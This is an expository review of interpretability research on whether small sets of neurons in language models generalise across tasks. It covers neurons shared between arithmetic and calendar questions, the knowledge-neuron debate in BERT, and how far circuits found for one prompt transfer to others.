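When the method grouped prompts from a mixture of tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, it placed at least 87% of the prompts in groups dominated by one variant. For four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups. The researchers also gave the method the number of variants within a task, which someone studying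 a new task wouldn't know. They treat the groups as hypotheses and leave open how to describe a group or assign a new prompt to one.

These circuits treat each MLP block as a unit, so a circuit could transfer even if the model used different neurons inside the block. The addition results are a good reason to look at individual neurons.

### The same neurons for sums and months

The strongest evidence that neurons can work across tasks comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for sums, and also asked questions like "What is six months after August?", with similar questions about hours and weekdays. They chose neurons as follows:

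1. For each task, find a small subspace of the residual stream that holds the answer. It has at most 16 dimensions out of 4,096. Copying only this part of the vector from another prompt should make the model give the other prompt's answer.
2. This worked almost perfectly right after the MLP block in layer 18, so look at the neurons in that block.
3. Measure how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the subspace, as a fraction of the vector's length. Keep neurons above 0.4. (A random vector would have about 0.06.)

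This gave 28 neurons for sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons for hours, and all of those for months and weekdays, were also among the 28 for sums. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.4 by eye, so the exact counts are largely arbitrary, but the overlap is far too large to be a coincidence.

They then zeroed either the 28 neurons or all the others in layer 18:

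| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | Only the 28 zeroed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |

The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution on all four tasks. The other 31 layers and all the attention heads stayed active, so these neurons did not produce the answers alone.

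Another experiment suggests that the shared neurons do the same thing in each task. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the second month, because 14 is two more than 12. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. This revealed the expected sum in more than 60% of such prompts and never produced the name of a month. The model therefore seems to add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and convert the result into a month in later layers.

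The neurons' activations fit this account. They rise and fall as the sum increases, repeating every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. None repeats every 12 or 7, the intervals one might expect for months and weekdays. The neurons that repeat every 100 matter only for ordinary addition, the one task here with sums above 100.

Feucht and colleagues also tried six other wordings. In five, keeping only the 28 neurons in layer 18 left accuracy at most 8 percentage points below the intact model's. The exception was a question about when a flight leaves, which the intact model answered correctly 39% of the time. Accuracy fell to 20% with only the 28 neurons kept and to 23% with them zeroed. So the same set transfers from sums to months but fails on one rewording of the hours task. Researchers therefore can't assume that a set that passes a harder test will also pass easier ones.

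The results cover only questions that go forward in time, not ones like "What month is four months before July?" Feucht and colleagues also couldn't work out how the model numbers the weekdays. In one experiment, the results fit best if Monday is 5, but in another they fit best if Saturday is 0.

### Symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues chose their arithmetic neurons by comparing problems written in symbols, in words and in Python code. For each format, they estimated every neuron's effect from gradients, then measured the effects of the top 2,000 in each layer directly by swapping in activations from another problem. They listed the top 200 in each layer from layer 16 onwards for each format, and kept the neurons that were on all three lists.

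For addition in Llama-3-8B, this gave 784 shared neurons, whereas three random lists of this size would typically share fewer than one. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and smaller at lower ranks, so lower-ranked neurons tend to be more specific to one format. Ablating the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness in all three formats, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

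Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems the model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction mistakes and 80% to 85% of multiplication mistakes. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that such failures come mostly from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

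This shows that the model can use the same activations in either format, but it is weaker evidence about why the model failed. Both runs used the same numbers, so the copied activations may already have contained the right answer. Copying them could then correct the mistake even if the model had worked out that answer in a different way.

The neurons also don't always have the same role in each format. When the researchers labelled them by the kinds of numerical pattern described earlier, only 54% of the addition neurons got exactly the same labels in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 31%. This is much more agreement than chance would produce, but a label based on problems written in symbols may still be wrong or incomplete for word problems.

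In both neuron studies, much of addition depends on the same neurons whether the prompt uses symbols or words, and Rai and colleagues' results suggest the same is true of connections. The difference between 28 and 784 neurons is smaller than it looks, because the 784 are spread over 16 layers, which is 49 per layer.

The studies differ more in how they describe the computation. Naganna and colleagues adopt the "bag of heuristics" account described earlier. Feucht and colleagues describe a more organised process, in which neurons with the same interval combine to represent the sum's position within that interval. These descriptions may partly overlap, because a neuron that responds when the sum ends in 4 follows a simple heuristic and its activation also repeats every 10. Checking whether the 28 neurons are among the 784 would help test this, although the studies used slightly different versions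 of Llama.

### Do neurons store facts?

The oldest dispute about whether small sets of neurons generalise concerns facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons in BERT that express particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave the model prompts with the answer left blank and used integrated gradients to score each neuron. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that had at least 20% of the highest score.

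They expected some of these neurons to be responding to grammar or word choice. To remove those neurons, they wrote each fact in almost nine ways on average and kept only neurons that appeared on the lists for most of the wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the required share of wordings until the average fell between 2 and 5.

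Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations increased it by 31%. A 50% probability for "Dublin", for example, would still be about 35% without the neurons. Changing neurons picked by activation alone had almost no effect. The neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different types shared 0.09.

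Dai and colleagues had used the paraphrases to help choose the neurons, so they tested the neurons on new sentences from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first. This is useful evidence, but the comparison is flawed because the blank replaced the answer in the first group and a random word in the second. Some of the difference could come from neurons that respond whenever the missing word is a name.

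In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. In BERT, the singular words "this" and "that" shared one high-scoring neuron, and the plural words "these" and "those" shared another. The method can therefore trace grammatical number to two neurons, just as it can trace a fact to four.

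This weakens the argument that finding a small set means finding stored knowledge. The neurons for facts may still be important, since a model could use small sets for both. Niu and colleagues also report that editing the neurons mostly shifted probabilities and rarely changed the model's top answer. They argue that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns", which make certain words more likely in certain contexts.

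They also propose two stricter tests for an edited fact:

- Symmetry: if an edit makes the model say that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada.
- Synonyms: if an edit changes who treats a toothache, it should also change who treats tooth pain.

An editing method called ROME, which changes MLP weights instead of activations, failed both tests. Whether this is evidence against the idea that models store facts depends on what one means by knowledge. A model might store the two directions of a fact separately, and neurons could then correctly explain one direction without affecting the other. But calling them the neurons for "the capital of Canada" would be too broad, because they would explain only one direction.

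*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that a fact can be spread across many neurons, some of which contribute very little, so the few that a method identifies have a limited effect. It proposes learned features as better units, and reports that editing features worked better than editing neurons on rephrased questions.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that "knowledge neurons" don't store facts. It repeats Dai and colleagues' method on 20 prompts in a single layer of 3,072 neurons. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 neurons belonged to the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of these neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. *Darkness Visible*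 concludes that the neurons control the flow of information and that attention supplies the facts.

The increase is surprising, because ablating a single neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability. Perhaps the neurons affect each other, or the ranking was by size of effect, regardless of sign. The sample is also small, and the top 20 neurons in one layer are quite a different selection from the roughly four per fact that Dai and colleagues kept from the whole model.

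Still, the result shows a weakness of filtering by paraphrase. A neuron that matters for every fact also matters for every wording of one fact, so it passes the filter easily. Paraphrases can be used to check whether a neuron acts on all the prompts about Dublin, but checking whether it acts on much else requires prompts about other facts. Dai and colleagues also compared neurons between facts, and the small overlap they found is probably better evidence for their claim than the paraphrase filter.

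### A true account of one prompt

A set of neurons can correctly explain a model's answer to one question even if it fails on every other question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example, following up on a case in Cammarata's essay where removing 18 neurons made a larger model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*.

Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer is "Scar", and the intermediate answer is "Simba". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with their activations when the model was asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" After this change, the models ranked the intermediate answer above the right one on 28 of 32 questions. Replacing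 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then kept the neurons fixed and changed the question. The table gives the typical effect of the replacement as a share of the model's original preference for the right answer, so the preference reverses above 1:

| Model | Question used to choose the neurons | Other two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.89 | 0.09 |
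| Gemma-3-1B | 1.82 | 0.11 |

When the original question was rephrased, nearly the same subsets of the 12 neurons had the largest effects. The neurons for *The Lion King* matter for that question in more than one wording, but they explain little about how the model answers a question about the Eiffel Tower. This pilot study used a few questions and one random set for each, but the difference is large and appears in all three models.

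A set of neurons can explain a model's answer to one prompt but not another. Suppose a model uses neurons 1 to 3 to answer the question about *The Lion King* and neurons 4 to 6 to answer the one about the Eiffel Tower. The claim that neurons 1 to 3 produced "Scar" is true, and a researcher can test it by ablating those neurons, or all the others, on that prompt. The fact that they don't explain the Eiffel Tower answer refutes only the broader claim that the model uses them to answer two-step questions in general.

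A set of neurons can also transfer well without explaining any particular answer. In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capitals with two options, labelled A and B. Zeroing 12 neurons reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The neurons supply something the model needs for this kind of question, but there was no sign that they carry information about any particular city.

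Labelling a set of neurons often turns a claim about one prompt into a general claim. If a researcher finds a neuron that matters for "The keys to the cabinet" and labels it "plural subject", the label implies that the neuron also matters for other sentences with plural subjects. But the label "the word 'keys'" fits this prompt equally well. To distinguish the two, the researcher needs prompts that fit only one label, such as "The dogs near the fence", which has a plural subject but not the word "keys", or "He keys in the code", where "keys" is a verb and the subject is singular.
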